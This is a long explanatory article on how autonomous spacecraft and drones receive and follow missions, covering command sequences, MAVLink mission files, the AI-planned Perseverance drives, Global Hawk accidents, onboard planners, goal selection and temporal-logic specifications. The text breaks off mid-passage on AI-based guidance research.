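# How autonomous spacecraft and drones are given missions and kept to them

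## Why distant vehicles must decide for themselves

Autonomous spacecraft and drones include space probes, planetary rovers, satellites and unmanned aircraft. They carry out missions with nobody aboard and, for some or all of the time, nobody steering remotely. People state in advance what they want from the vehicle, and its software makes the decisions they have left open. A vehicle on another planet must decide for itself mainly because of the communication delay. By the time a person has seen a problem and responded, the vehicle has already moved.

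Mars is on average 225 million km from Earth. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, so they take about 12.5 minutes to get there. Controllers call this the one-way light time. The two-way light time, as the European Space Agency's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains, is how long a message and its reply take. At this distance, it is 25 minutes. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, has a top wheel speed of 4.2 cm per second, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Mobility* page. If the rover sends a picture and keeps driving at that speed, it travels 63 m before a reply can arrive, even if the people on Earth need no time to study the picture.

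The figure depends on the rover's speed and its distance from Earth. When Perseverance steers itself and checks for hazards, it averages about 110 m an hour, or 46 m in 25 minutes. Curiosity, the older rover, has to stop to process its images, so it covers only 15 to 18 m an hour, or about 7 m in 25 minutes. Mars can also be much further away than average. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives a distance of 362 million km for two drives in December 2025, whose routes an AI model planned. At that range the signal takes 20 minutes each way, and a rover at top speed covers about 100 m during the 40-minute round trip.

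Light time is only the minimum delay. A rover's contacts with Earth come at set hours, and JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) compares the rover to a lone driver who gets at most one phone call a day. When the Sun lies between Earth and a probe, an alignment called conjunction, contact can stop altogether. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), the current edition of the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, therefore requires a spacecraft to continue normal operations without ground contact for a period that each mission sets. For deep-space missions this is typically 10 days plus the longest conjunction. The standard also has each mission set a minimum response time in hours, and no situation, normal or otherwise, may require people on the ground to react faster.

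Drones have little signal delay, but they can lose contact with their operators. A radio signal crosses 10 km in about 33 millionths of a second, so a pilot can steer in real time as long as the link holds. But hills and buildings block the signal, other transmitters interfere with it, and an opponent can jam it. Operators call the loss of the radio connection a lost link. A drone cruising at 15 m per second flies 900 m in a minute without contact. It cannot park as a rover can, because a multirotor drone drains its battery by hovering and a fixed-wing drone must keep moving to stay in the air. Even with a perfect link, an operator who watches twenty drones in turn has only three seconds a minute for each.

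### From intent to action

Designs differ, but most autonomous vehicles depend on the same chain: intent, mission specification, planner, executive, vehicle control, state estimate, fault protection, and a report to people. Suppose a storm has torn open the roof of a warehouse, and the owner asks a drone crew for a picture. That request passes through the whole chain. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on drones that can interpret requests in ordinary language, uses nearly the same example, the instruction to fly closer to the building and photograph the damaged area.

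The intent is what the people responsible want the mission to achieve and avoid, whether or not they have written it down. Here they want a picture sharp enough to judge the damage and the drone returned intact. They also don't want it to fly over the school playground next door, though nobody may mention this because it seems obvious.

The drone receives a mission specification, the written form of the intent. The crew might write a command sequence, a list of commands to execute at set times or in a set order, such as climb to 30 m, fly north for 40 seconds, and take a picture. They might instead give waypoints, fixed locations that the vehicle travels to and where it may start on new instructions. Rover planners usually space waypoints no more than 100 m apart, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Or the crew might state a goal,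 a result or state that the vehicle must bring about, without specifying the steps. GSAW's *Toward a Standard for Goal-Based Operations*, a set of slides from a working group on spacecraft control, gives the example of a rover whose only order is to be at position x,y.

Whichever form they choose, the crew will add constraints, which are conditions that must hold throughout the mission, such as a battery charge above 30%. A geofence is a constraint on position, a boundary that the vehicle must not cross. The crew will draw one around the playground if they think of it. The last part of the specification is a set of contingency rules, such as one that sends the drone home after 30 seconds of lost link.

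The planner is software that turns goals and constraints into a schedule of activities. It often works from a task network, a set of tasks with their preconditions, effects, time limits, priorities and dependencies. To take the picture, the drone must be in position with its camera on, and to fly home, it must have enough charge. If flying out against a headwind uses a lot of charge, the planner may drop a second, optional picture.

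On many missions, people on the ground still do this work, using planning tools to build a timeline and then converting it into commands. In *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) studied at JPL what changes when the planner moves on board, and concluded that some command authority moves with it. This is delegation, which means giving the vehicle authority to make a class of decisions within stated limits. The crew that lets the drone drop a picture has delegated that choice, but presumably not the choice to photograph a different warehouse.

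The executive carries out the plan, checks progress and reacts when a step fails. If the first picture comes out blurred, it can command another. The vehicle control layer below it turns an instruction such as "hold this position" into motor speeds many times a second.

All of these parts rely on the state estimate, which is the vehicle's estimate of its own position, motion and condition. Software computes it from satellite navigation, gyroscopes, cameras, battery sensors and other onboard sensors. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) gives a rover's position and orientation, an aircraft's velocity and the health of a battery as examples. The drone's route therefore leads to the roof's estimated position, which may differ from its actual one.

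Fault protection consists of onboard rules that detect failures and respond to them without waiting for people. If the battery runs low, for example, these rules may end a task before the vehicle takes a planned picture. A spacecraft usually also has a safe mode, a minimal state in which it maintains power, temperature and communication while it waits for instructions. ECSS requires spacecraft to handle each failure at the lowest level that can resolve it, such as by retrying a transfer on a data bus, and to pass unresolved failures up through higher levels, the last of which is the people on the ground.

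The drone then returns with its picture and a record of the flight. If it followed a command sequence, people can check that record against a prediction, because the sequence fixed what would happen and when. This is harder with an onboard planner because, as Castano and colleagues point out, a small change in the vehicle's state or surroundings can lead to a very different but still correct run of activities. A planner can also hide a weakening part by working around it. If the drone skips its optional picture on every flight, the cause may be headwinds or a dying battery. The crew need to know why the software made its choices as well as what the vehicle did.

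### Automatic and autonomous

Regulators and engineers disagree about what counts as "autonomous". *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes the two by how they handle unforeseen events. An automatic drone flies a route that the operator set before take-off, and a remote pilot must take over if something happens that the program does not cover. An autonomous drone handles such events by itself. The distinction matters because the EU bars autonomous drones from its "open" category, which covers low-risk flights.

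The EU drone rules on EUR-Lex (2025), the Union's legal database, define an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Read literally, this includes a drone with no radio that follows a fixed route, but not a drone that replans its entire flight while a pilot can override it. The CAA's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, British guidance on the same term, makes an exception for an automatic return home after a lost link, which does not count as autonomous even though the pilot cannot intervene.

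NASA defines autonomy as the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. An autonomous system may use automation or artificial intelligence, but neither is the same as autonomy. EASA, by contrast, includes artificial intelligence in its description of an autonomous drone. NASA's definition is more useful for tracing how a mission succeeds or fails because it concerns what the vehicle can do rather than whether somebody could have stopped it. A Mars rover that executes a fixed list of commands is only automatic, even though its drivers cannot reach it for 25 minutes at a time.

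*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* qualifies the term further by defining a system as autonomous only with respect to a given set of goals and a given set of uncertainties. A drone that can photograph a roof unaided in still air may be unable to do so in gusts, so calling a vehicle "autonomous" without specifying the goals and uncertainties leaves out most of what a buyer or regulator would want to know.

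### Four levels of onboard autonomy

For spacecraft, ECSS grades the execution of normal operations in four levels. The standard names no missions, so the examples here are approximate matches.

- E1 is execution mainly under real-time control from the ground, with stored commands only for safety. A newly launched Earth satellite fits, while engineers switch on its units one by one during passes over a ground station.
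- E2 is execution of operations that people have planned in advance and loaded into an onboard schedule. Cassini, the probe that toured Saturn, worked largely in this way. Its team drafted a command sequence two years before the main mission and began updating it about 20 weeks before execution, as Castano and colleagues recount.
- E3 is adaptive execution, in which events on board or outside trigger stored procedures. Perseverance's AutoNav software is a reasonable example, though it does more than the definition requires. People choose the destination, and the software replans the path around obstacles it detects on the way.
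- E4 is goal-oriented replanning on board. NASA tried it in flight in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent planned and ran activities on the probe Deep Space 1. More recently Castano and colleagues had spacecraft operators rehearse with mock-up tools for a tour of Neptune and its moon Triton. Neptune is about four hours away by radio and each flyby is short, so a reply from Earth could easily come after the chance to observe had passed.

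These levels describe functions more than whole spacecraft. A rover can steer itself around rocks at E3 while its instruments follow an E2 schedule, and the standard requires that ground controllers be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately. The levels also leave out fault protection, which has its own requirements, so an E1 satellite may still have elaborate rules for protecting itself. They don't grade how a person and a machine share a single decision, which other scales cover.

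### What the vehicle has to go on

At E4, and to a lesser degree at lower levels, much depends on how well the goals represent the purpose behind them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes the mission, which is the purpose, from the goals, which specify what the vehicle must achieve to fulfil it. Different goals can serve the same mission. The warehouse owner wants to learn whether the building is safe to enter, and the drone's goal might be to take one picture from above. If smoke hides the roof, two pictures from the side might serve the purpose just as well, but a drone whose specification contains only the overhead picture has no basis for switching to them.

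Sifakis also distinguishes transient goals, which are finished once the vehicle reaches them, from invariant goals, which it must respect the whole time. The invariant goals are the constraints in a mission specification. A vehicle needs both sorts, since a drone with only constraints could satisfy them all by staying on the ground. Neither sort includes the reason for the goal. Castano and colleagues found that most missions measure progress against goals largely informally, which suggests that teams often remember, but don't write down, which question a given picture was meant to answer.

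The central problem is that a vehicle acts on its mission specification and its state estimate, and either can be wrong. The specification may not match what people meant. If the crew forgot to set a geofence around a playground, a drone may fly over the playground on its shortest way home. It would satisfy every constraint, so there would be no fault to detect. The state estimate can also be inaccurate. Perseverance tracks its position by comparing camera images taken every few feet, and small errors add up over a long drive until the estimate may be off by as much as 35 m, according to JPL. In February 2026, the rover began using software that corrects its position estimate on board. Until then, the rover could end a drive early because hazardous ground might be too close, then wait, sometimes for a day or more, for people on Earth to work out where it was.

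The rover only lost driving time from that error, because it could safely stop when in doubt. Stopping is often unsafe for a drone that is low on charge in a crosswind.

Repairing one gap does little to repair the other. A drone with better sensors will follow a badly written specification more exactly. A well-drawn geofence is only as good as the position estimate the software compares with it, so a 20 m margin around the playground does not protect it if the estimate is 35 m off. The flight record contains the same error because its positions come from that estimate, and it may place the drone over the roof when it was over the street. The photograph is better evidence of where the drone was. Perseverance's team also used images to check position. After each drive, the rover sent back a full panorama, and mapping experts found its true position by matching the view with pictures from orbit.

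## Missions written as instructions

The most direct way to specify a mission is to write a list of instructions, such as a spacecraft's command sequence or the mission file a crew loads into a drone. The people who write the list make most of the decisions before the vehicle moves, so they can read and simulate the whole mission beforehand. They also have to foresee the conditions in which every step will run.

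### How a team makes a command sequence

Work on a command sequence starts with an activity plan, a timetable of what the scientists want and what the engineers need, with estimates of the time, energy and data each activity will use. On 19 June 2025 the Perseverance rover drove 411.7 m, then a record for one Martian day, and the timetable was a large part of the reason. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) recount in *Roving on the Edge* that the team scheduled the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm and end just before the low Sun shone into the cameras. Partway through, the rover had to measure its orientation from the Sun, which works only once the Sun has dropped far enough, so the team scheduled that step late enough after noon to avoid a wait.

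Engineers then check the plan against flight rules, the written limits that every sequence must stay within. A rule might forbid driving with the robotic arm extended, which could damage it. Perseverance's team secures the arm before a drive for this reason. Software can do much of this checking because the rules concern things in the plan, such as the order of two activities or the temperature of a motor.

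Sequencing turns each activity into commands. Maimone and colleagues describe a short sequence that protects the brakes on the rover's wheels. The motors can shift slightly overnight, so releasing the toothed brakes in the morning may scrape them. The sequence switches on a mode that holds the motors still while the brakes release, makes a small movement that uses all the drive and steering motors, and switches the mode off again. Planners run it only for the first movement after the rover wakes. An outside force might still turn a motor if a wheel were resting on a rock or a steep slope. The sequence therefore relies on the rover starting the day parked somewhere safe, as it normally does, but this assumption doesn't appear in any of the commands.

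After a simulation, the team sends the sequence to Mars through the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of large antennas. A plan may have to cover several days. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, wrote that a three-day drive plan needs three times as many path segments and terrain evaluations, all of which the team must prepare and review in a single planning day. Planners also can't know exactly where the first day's drive will end, so the second day's instructions have to work from a range of starting points.

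The commands also set how far the rover may depart from the path sent from Earth. In UNGUARDED mode, it only follows that path. In GUARDED mode, it stops if it detects an obstacle ahead, and in AVOID_ALL mode, it steers around obstacles and keep-out zones drawn by planners. By December 2025, Perseverance had covered about 23% of its distance in UNGUARDED mode and 75% in AVOID_ALL, according to Maimone and colleagues. Planners set a time limit for a self-steered drive and expect the rover to reach it. The rover logs the cut-off as a fault, but Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, treat it as the normal ending because the rover has then used all its driving time.

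Until October 2023, Perseverance ran its activities at times that the ground team had set in advance, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. If an activity finished early, the rover sat idle until the next start time. Software that reschedules activities on board has since raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). That gain is a rough measure of how much productivity the rover had been losing to fixed start times.

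### A drone mission file, item by item

Many small drones receive their missions through MAVLink, an open protocol that drones and ground stations use to exchange messages. In MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol*, a mission is a numbered list of items. Each item has a command code and up to seven parameters, whose meaning depends on the command. NAV commands move the vehicle, DO commands take effect immediately, and CONDITION commands pause the list, for example for a set time.

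A takeoff item gives the altitude to climb to. A separate field, the frame, determines whether the drone measures altitude from sea level, from its home position or from the ground below. If the storm-damaged warehouse stands 200 m above sea level, a command to fly at 30 m that is mistakenly set in the sea-level frame puts the target altitude 170 m underground.

A waypoint item gives a latitude, a longitude and an altitude. MAVLink stores the first two as whole numbers, in units of ten-millionths of a degree (about 1 cm). No drone hits a point that exactly, so the item also has an acceptance radius. In *Messages V2*, the French drone maker Parrot's reference for its own aircraft, a waypoint counts as reached once the drone touches a sphere of that radius around it. If the crew enter zero, the radius defaults to 5 m. The drone may then turn 5 m short of the roof's edge and miss damage in the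 corner.

Another parameter of the waypoint item is the hold time, the number of seconds to wait at the point. Parrot's drones ignore it. If a crew relied on a five-second hold to get a sharp picture, some aircraft would wait, but a Parrot would fly straight on. According to MAVLink's documentation, not every system supports every command. The same mission file can therefore produce different flights on different aircraft.

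A speed-change item applies from its place in the list onwards, and a landing item gives the location where the vehicle should descend. The following file is for surveying a 60 m long warehouse roof in two passes, 15 m apart. It describes positions in words, whereas a real file would use coordinates.

| Item | Command | Main values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takeoff | 30 m above the car park | Drone climbs |
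| 1 | Change speed | 4 m per second | Speed applies to the rest of the flight |
| 2 | Waypoint | West edge of roof, southern line; 30 m; radius 2 m | Drone flies to the start of the first pass |
| 3 | Camera trigger | One picture every 8 m | Camera starts |
| 4 | Waypoint | East edge, southern line; 30 m; radius 2 m | First pass |
| 5 | Waypoint | East edge, northern line; 30 m; radius 2 m | Drone moves 15 m north |
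| 6 | Waypoint | West edge, northern line; 30 m; radius 2 m | Second pass |
| 7 | Camera trigger | 0 m | Camera stops |
| 8 | Waypoint | Above the car park; 30 m; radius 2 m | Drone flies back |
| 9 | Land | Car park | Drone descends |

The camera takes a picture every two seconds, about 17 in all. To load the file, the ground station sends the number of items, and the drone requests them one at a time, in order. If an item doesn't arrive, the drone requests it again. The drone keeps its old mission until the new one is complete, so the crew can be fairly sure that it holds the file they wrote.

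The mission file leaves out much of what the operators want. It specifies where the camera fires but not how sharp the pictures must be. If rain got on the lens, the drone would still report each waypoint as reached and finish its mission with 17 useless pictures. The file also doesn't indicate that the torn half of the roof matters more than the intact half, so the drone has no basis for choosing between them if a headwind drains the battery.

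The file also doesn't contain the geofence around the school playground. In MAVLink the fence is a separate plan, which the crew must upload on its own and the drone stores apart from the survey, so the drone can hold a correct survey file with no fence or an old one from another site. Drones that support the feature broadcast an identifier for each plan they hold, which the ground station can compare with its own copy. A fence identifier of zero can mean either that the drone has no fence or that its software doesn't support the comparison.

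### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

An AI model can also write instructions for a spacecraft. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints generated by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. JPL's engineers wanted to find out whether the model could do some of the slow work of laying out a route. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to give it data and experience from years of rover driving.

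Claude chose the route using images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and slope data derived from elevation models. According to JPL, it identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints. It built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its draft. It also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that engineers first developed for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports that Claude chose the destination.

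The engineers decided what information Claude received, what to change in its route and whether to send it. Anthropic describes their changes as minor and gives one example. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the rover drivers split the route more finely there than Claude had. The map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that on 10 December they also planned the short first stretch themselves, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. JPL's announcement describes a route created without the input of human route planners, which is too strong because people partly planned and corrected the drives.

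JPL's team also ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables, which are the values a rover reports about its condition and movements. The team used the simulation to test whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, project the rover's positions and check for hazards along the way. According to Anthropic, the mission uses this simulation every day, so Claude's commands went through a check that also applies to human planners' commands.

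The rover's own navigation system chose the route between waypoints. It compared possible paths moment by moment, and planners can see why it selected one in JPL's animation *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. It could choose paths only within "keep-in zones" marked on the map beforehand. NASA does not specify whether Claude or the engineers drew these zones. The rover drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m in two and a half hours on 10 December.

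Two safe drives are weak evidence that Claude plans good routes, because engineers had already corrected the routes and the rover could steer around some of the rocks that a poor route would have run into. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, but this is a forecast from the company that makes the model. The one correction with a published explanation is more informative. Claude lacked pictures that the human planners had, so the obvious next step is to supply them. The engineers could spot the problem because waypoints are easy to inspect, whether a person or a model wrote them.

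In August 2026, Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (2026) still described AI route planning as a tool NASA was testing. It is unclear whether Claude has planned any drives since December. The two December drives total 456 m, about 1% of the rover's total distance, which had passed 45 km by October 2026 (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*, 2026).

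### The Global Hawk taxi accident

On 6 December 1999 a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone that the US Air Force was testing, landed normally at Edwards Air Force Base in California and stopped. Liang (2000) reported in *Air Force* that it then accelerated and veered off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. The aircraft was executing a command to taxi at 155 knots (287 km per hour), according to Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*. The accident caused $5.3 million in damage.

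*Innovative Development* (Drezner and Leonard, 2002), a study of the test program by the research organisation RAND, traces how the aircraft came to use that part of its plan. A temperature problem in the avionics bay led the crew to command an early return, which put the aircraft into contingency mode. Heavy air traffic at Edwards then forced it onto a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. Nobody had validated the taxi commands in that plan, which made the aircraft accelerate and turn right, as it would after takeoff.

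Drezner and Leonard do not identify who or what entered the 155-knot value. The commands resembled those for the start of a flight, so values meant for flight may have ended up in the taxi section. Liang, citing an Air Force statement, attributes the accident to a software glitch, while Drezner and Leonard call it a mission planning failure. Both explanations can be true if planning software produced the bad value. In either case, the fault was in the mission specification, which the aircraft followed.

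The reasons nobody caught the error are clearer. Planning one flight took weeks or months, and the Air Force planning system that Global Hawk's software had to work with was not designed for long missions with hundreds of waypoints. The demonstration phase had become shorter, but the staff still had to produce the flights, and they were working on five or more mission plans at once. Members of the Air Force squadron that helped plan the flights said afterwards that they had expected a breakdown. Money was also part of the problem. The contractors knew when they bid that a planning system fit for sustained use would cost significantly more, and the program deliberately left it out because its purpose was to show that the drone was militarily useful.

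An aircraft flies its normal route on every mission but never flies most of its contingency routes, so an error in a contingency route can go unnoticed through many successful flights. The accident happened on the program's 41st flight. A flight rule capping every taxi command at, say, 20 knots would have caught the incorrect speed even if nobody had foreseen the overheating, the traffic or the secondary plan. After the accident, the program changed its validation procedures and stopped flying until March 2000. The Air Force's flight test centre took over responsibility for the tests from the contractor. Some participants thought the centre would have worked more slowly if it had been in charge, and might have avoided the accident.

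Earlier in 1999, another Global Hawk had followed a command that was not meant for it. On 29 March, officials at Nellis Air Force Base were testing equipment for a coming exercise and transmitted the code that ends a flight. They did not know that a Global Hawk was flying over China Lake, in the area that Edwards controlled, high enough to receive the signal. With no pilot on board to disregard the command, the aircraft responded as designed and crashed, a loss of about $45 million. The accident happened because the two test ranges had not properly coordinated their radio frequencies.

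### Conditions the author did not foresee

Instructions are predictable and easy to check, because people or software can compare every line with a limit. Planners can also tailor them to a known difficulty. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its cameras found nothing to track, and it stopped with faults on two drives. Maimone and colleagues report that, for the next drive, planners disabled the standard response to these failures and wrote a check that required one successful position measurement every 20 m. That distance was chosen because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned that far without progress. The planners accepted the risk partly because the ground was firm.

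Checking a rover's commands cannot reveal that planners have misjudged the conditions it will meet. When Perseverance was climbing out of Jezero Crater, planners expected an easy drive up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees because it looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. The soil was much looser, the wheels slipped, and drive after drive ended in a fault. The rover stopped each time, and the planners could try other approaches, including driving backwards across the slope, until it reached firmer ground.

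An aircraft in flight cannot stop like that, so its instructions must cover more cases, and they may also depend on what people do. On 6 August 2021 a workstation locked up during a Global Hawk flight in North Dakota, and the aircraft turned for home on a preprogrammed route. It did not descend as planned because the pilot had failed to cut the ground station's connection before the aircraft reached the start of its approach, according to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*. It crashed in a field near its base.

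Planners still code a Global Hawk's waypoints weeks before a flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They can include extra waypoints, such as an alternative airfield, that the aircraft ignores unless the pilot selects them. If they leave an airfield out, the pilot cannot send the aircraft to land there automatically, even if the runway is suitable.

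## Missions written as goals and constraints

When people give a vehicle goals instead of instructions, they do not have to foresee the conditions in which every step will run, but they must specify what counts as success and what the vehicle should give up if it cannot do everything. Errors in these specifications can be harder to spot than a faulty instruction such as a taxi speed of 155 knots, because each specification may look reasonable by itself.

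### What a task network records

A command sequence doesn't include the reason for any command. Suppose a drone's file turns on a camera heater at 10:00 and takes a picture at 10:20. The engineers know the picture depends on the heater, but the file doesn't connect the two. If the heater fails, the drone takes the picture with a cold camera. A spacecraft might instead go into safe mode and miss later activities it could have carried out safely, as Troesch, Mirza and colleagues point out in *MEXEC* (2020).

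MEXEC, short for Multi-mission Executive, is JPL's software for planning and executing activities on board a spacecraft. People on the ground send it a task network that lists each task's conditions and expected effects. The table shows how the network's fields might look for the warehouse drone.

| Field | Purpose | Example: photograph the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Command | What to execute, which may be a whole sequence | Trigger the camera |
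| Constraints | Conditions before, during or after the task | Before: drone over the roof, camera on. During: charge above 30% |
| Impacts | Expected effects on states and resources | Uses 2 Wh; adds one picture to memory |
| Priority | Rank that people set for scheduling | 1 |
| Timing | Start time and how long to wait for the constraints | Start at 10:20; give up after 60 seconds |
| Immediate response | Command that the executive sends if the task fails | Hold position |
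| Contingency | Change that the planner makes after a failure | Add a second attempt |

The planner projects how each state or resource will change over time. Scheduling a task that uses 10 Wh lowers the expected charge from that point on. The planner looks for a start time at which no task's constraints conflict with these projections. Shortly before the start, it passes the task to the executive, which checks the constraints again using the latest state of the spacecraft.

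The network retains a reason when one task's constraint refers to another task or its effects. Troesch and colleagues demonstrated this with a problem from ASTERIA, a small space telescope that JPL and MIT developed. ASTERIA pointed itself using reaction wheels, which stored momentum as outside forces pushed on the spacecraft. With too much momentum, it would have lost control of its pointing, so above a set threshold its fault protection put it into safe mode and reset it. Each reset cancelled all upcoming observations, and operators had to use the next radio contacts for recovery. They scheduled observations conservatively to avoid this.

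For the test, the team added a monitor task that required momentum to stay below a lower threshold. They allowed science observations only while the monitor was running. If momentum exceeds the threshold, the monitor task fails, and the executive immediately starts a sequence that sheds momentum. The observations drop out of the schedule because their condition no longer holds. Once momentum has fallen, the planner schedules a new monitor and the observations resume. Radio contacts have no such condition, so they go ahead regardless of momentum.

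Momentum crossed the threshold four times during the test, and MEXEC recovered each time without triggering safe mode. The crossings happened between observations, so the test did not show how well MEXEC handles an interruption during one. The team had to use a ground testbed with simulated sensor data because ASTERIA had stopped communicating before the planned flight test.

MEXEC first flew on ASTERIA from 4 to 20 September 2019, when it ran observations of a star, New York City, the Moon and the asteroid Vesta. For that flight, the team translated existing sequences into task networks. The tasks had to run in a numbered order, so the networks contained no more of the reasons behind them than the sequences had. In ground tests, ASTERIA reported a sequence as complete once it had started it, so the next task could begin too early. The team fixed this by adding a constraint that no other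 sequence be running. A task network contains only the reasons that people put into it, and those people can be wrong about how the vehicle behaves.

Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022) write in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* that relationships between goals usually emerge in a team's discussions, and that missions don't typically record them. They add that people may be unable to state formally what they want, or may not fully understand the trade-offs. Their proposed tools connect each goal to the scientific question behind it and to a measure of progress, such as hours of a particular observation. This helps teams negotiate priorities when, as is usual, time, power and radio capacity don't cover everything they want.

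### Too many goals for one battery

Suppose a drone has 100 Wh of energy available for three surveys, and the crew have given each one a value.

| Survey | Value | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 Wh |
| B | 7 | 50 Wh |
| C | 6 | 45 Wh |

A and B together need 110 Wh, and A and C need 105 Wh, so the drone can do either A alone or both B and C, which together need 95 Wh. Under strict priority, the planner picks A first, and the remaining 40 Wh is too little for either of the others, so the total value is 10. A planner that maximises total value picks B and C, for a total of 13.

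Under strict priority, no number of lower-priority goals can displace a higher-priority one. Rabideau, Chien and McLaren (2009), in *Tractable Goal Selection with Oversubscribed Resources*, built a goal selector around this rule after working on Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite whose scientists were most comfortable with strict priority. The rule is easy to check by going down the list of goals and needs little computing power. Perseverance's onboard planner also places activities in priority order and doesn't move them afterward. Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, explain that this makes the schedule less efficient but leaves more of the rover's 133 MHz processor for other software.

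*Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (2004) describes going down the list as the usual practice when there are too many goals. The method gives reasonable schedules for a satellite that can turn quickly between targets, presumably because one observation then rarely interferes with another. It does worse when a single goal takes most of a shared resource, as survey A does.

Energy is the main limit for the Europa Lander, a proposed mission to one of Jupiter's moons. It would run on a non-rechargeable battery and be out of contact for more than 42 of every 84 hours. Russino, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution*, therefore designed a planner that searches for the set of tasks with the highest total value within the battery's capacity. It counts the value of a sample only once the results reach Earth. Otherwise, it might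 use the last of the battery to dig up a sample and be unable to send back the results. In a more complex version of the mission, the planner takes groups of tasks in order of priority and maximises the value within each group.

Strict priority also maximises total value if the goals are given different numbers. If the crew had valued A at 4, B at 2 and C at 1, then B and C together would be worth only 3, and both rules would choose A. Rabideau and colleagues say more generally that their selector maximises total value if each goal outweighs all the goals below it combined and no two goals share a priority. The choice between the rules therefore depends on what the crew meant by 10, 7 and 6.

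If survey A will determine whether anyone can safely enter the warehouse, the drone should do A, because no number of other surveys can replace it. If the surveys are for three different customers and the values are their fees, the drone should do B and C. The table would be the same in both cases, so the selection rule is part of the intent. A crew that never discusses the rule still adopts one when they choose their planning software.

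Adding up the values also assumes that each task's value doesn't depend on the others. If B and C photograph the same wall from different angles, the second survey may add little to the first, and a total of 13 would then overstate what the pair is worth. Russino and colleagues leave values that depend on other tasks to future work. Constraints can also change the answer. If 100 Wh is a full battery and charge must stay above 30%, the drone can use only 70 Wh. It can no longer do both B and C, and both rules lead to A.

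### A mission as a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for describing conditions over time precisely enough for software to check them. It adds time operators to ordinary true-or-false statements. F p ("eventually") means p is true now or at some later point, and G p ("always") means p is true now and at every later point. A time limit can follow the operator, so F[0, 300 s] p means p is true at some point within 300 seconds. In signal temporal logic, a widely used version, the basic statements can compare measured quantities with numbers, such as charge < 30%.

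Suppose the drone must eventually photograph the warehouse and never enter the zone over the playground. If its charge falls below 30%, it must be home within 300 seconds. With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if ... then", the mission is:

**F photo ∧ G ¬zone ∧ G (charge < 30% → F[0, 300 s] home)**

Suppose the drone takes its picture after 200 seconds, falls below 30% charge after 700 seconds, and gets home after 940 seconds and stays there, without ever entering the zone. This flight satisfies the formula because the drone got home 240 seconds after its charge fell below 30%. If it had arrived at 1,010 seconds, it would have been 10 seconds late and the formula would be false. The last condition also limits the flight before the battery runs low. A drone that is six minutes from home when its charge drops below 30% cannot comply, so the planner has to bring it closer before then.

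Rain on the lens causes the same problem here as it did with the mission file. If the software sets "photo" to true whenever the camera fires, a blurred picture satisfies the formula as well as a sharp one. Even a proof that the drone's software always satisfies the formula would not reveal this. The crew could replace "photo" with a condition that is true only if the picture passes a sharpness test and the roof fills half the frame. The drone would then have to try again after a blurred picture, but a sharp picture of the undamaged end of the roof would still pass.

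The formula has other gaps. It requires the drone to come home only if its charge falls below 30%, so a drone can land in a field and still comply if its charge stays above that level. The crew can fix this by replacing the first part with F (photo ∧ F home), which requires the drone to be home at the time of the picture or later. The photograph also has no deadline, so a drone that has sat on the ground for a week hasn't yet broken any condition.

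The formula also doesn't rank its conditions. If the wind picks up and the only way home within 300 seconds crosses the playground, the drone must break either the time limit or the rule against flying over the playground. A crew that would rather lose the drone than fly it over children must specify that separately.

### From ordinary language to a specification

Few operators write formulas, so researchers are trying to use AI models to turn simpler statements of intent into specifications. Two systems from Stanford University plan how one spacecraft approaches and inspects another. In both, an AI model makes the early decisions, and a conventional optimiser then calculates the trajectory and enforces the safety limits.

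Takubo and D'Amico (2026), in *Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models*, represent intent as a ranking of four priorities: fuel, time, observation and safety margin. A language model they trained for the task reads the ranking and picks a series of manoeuvres, which a second model turns into waypoints. An optimiser keeps the spacecraft out of a zone around its target, with a margin for uncertainty, even if the spacecraft suddenly loses control.

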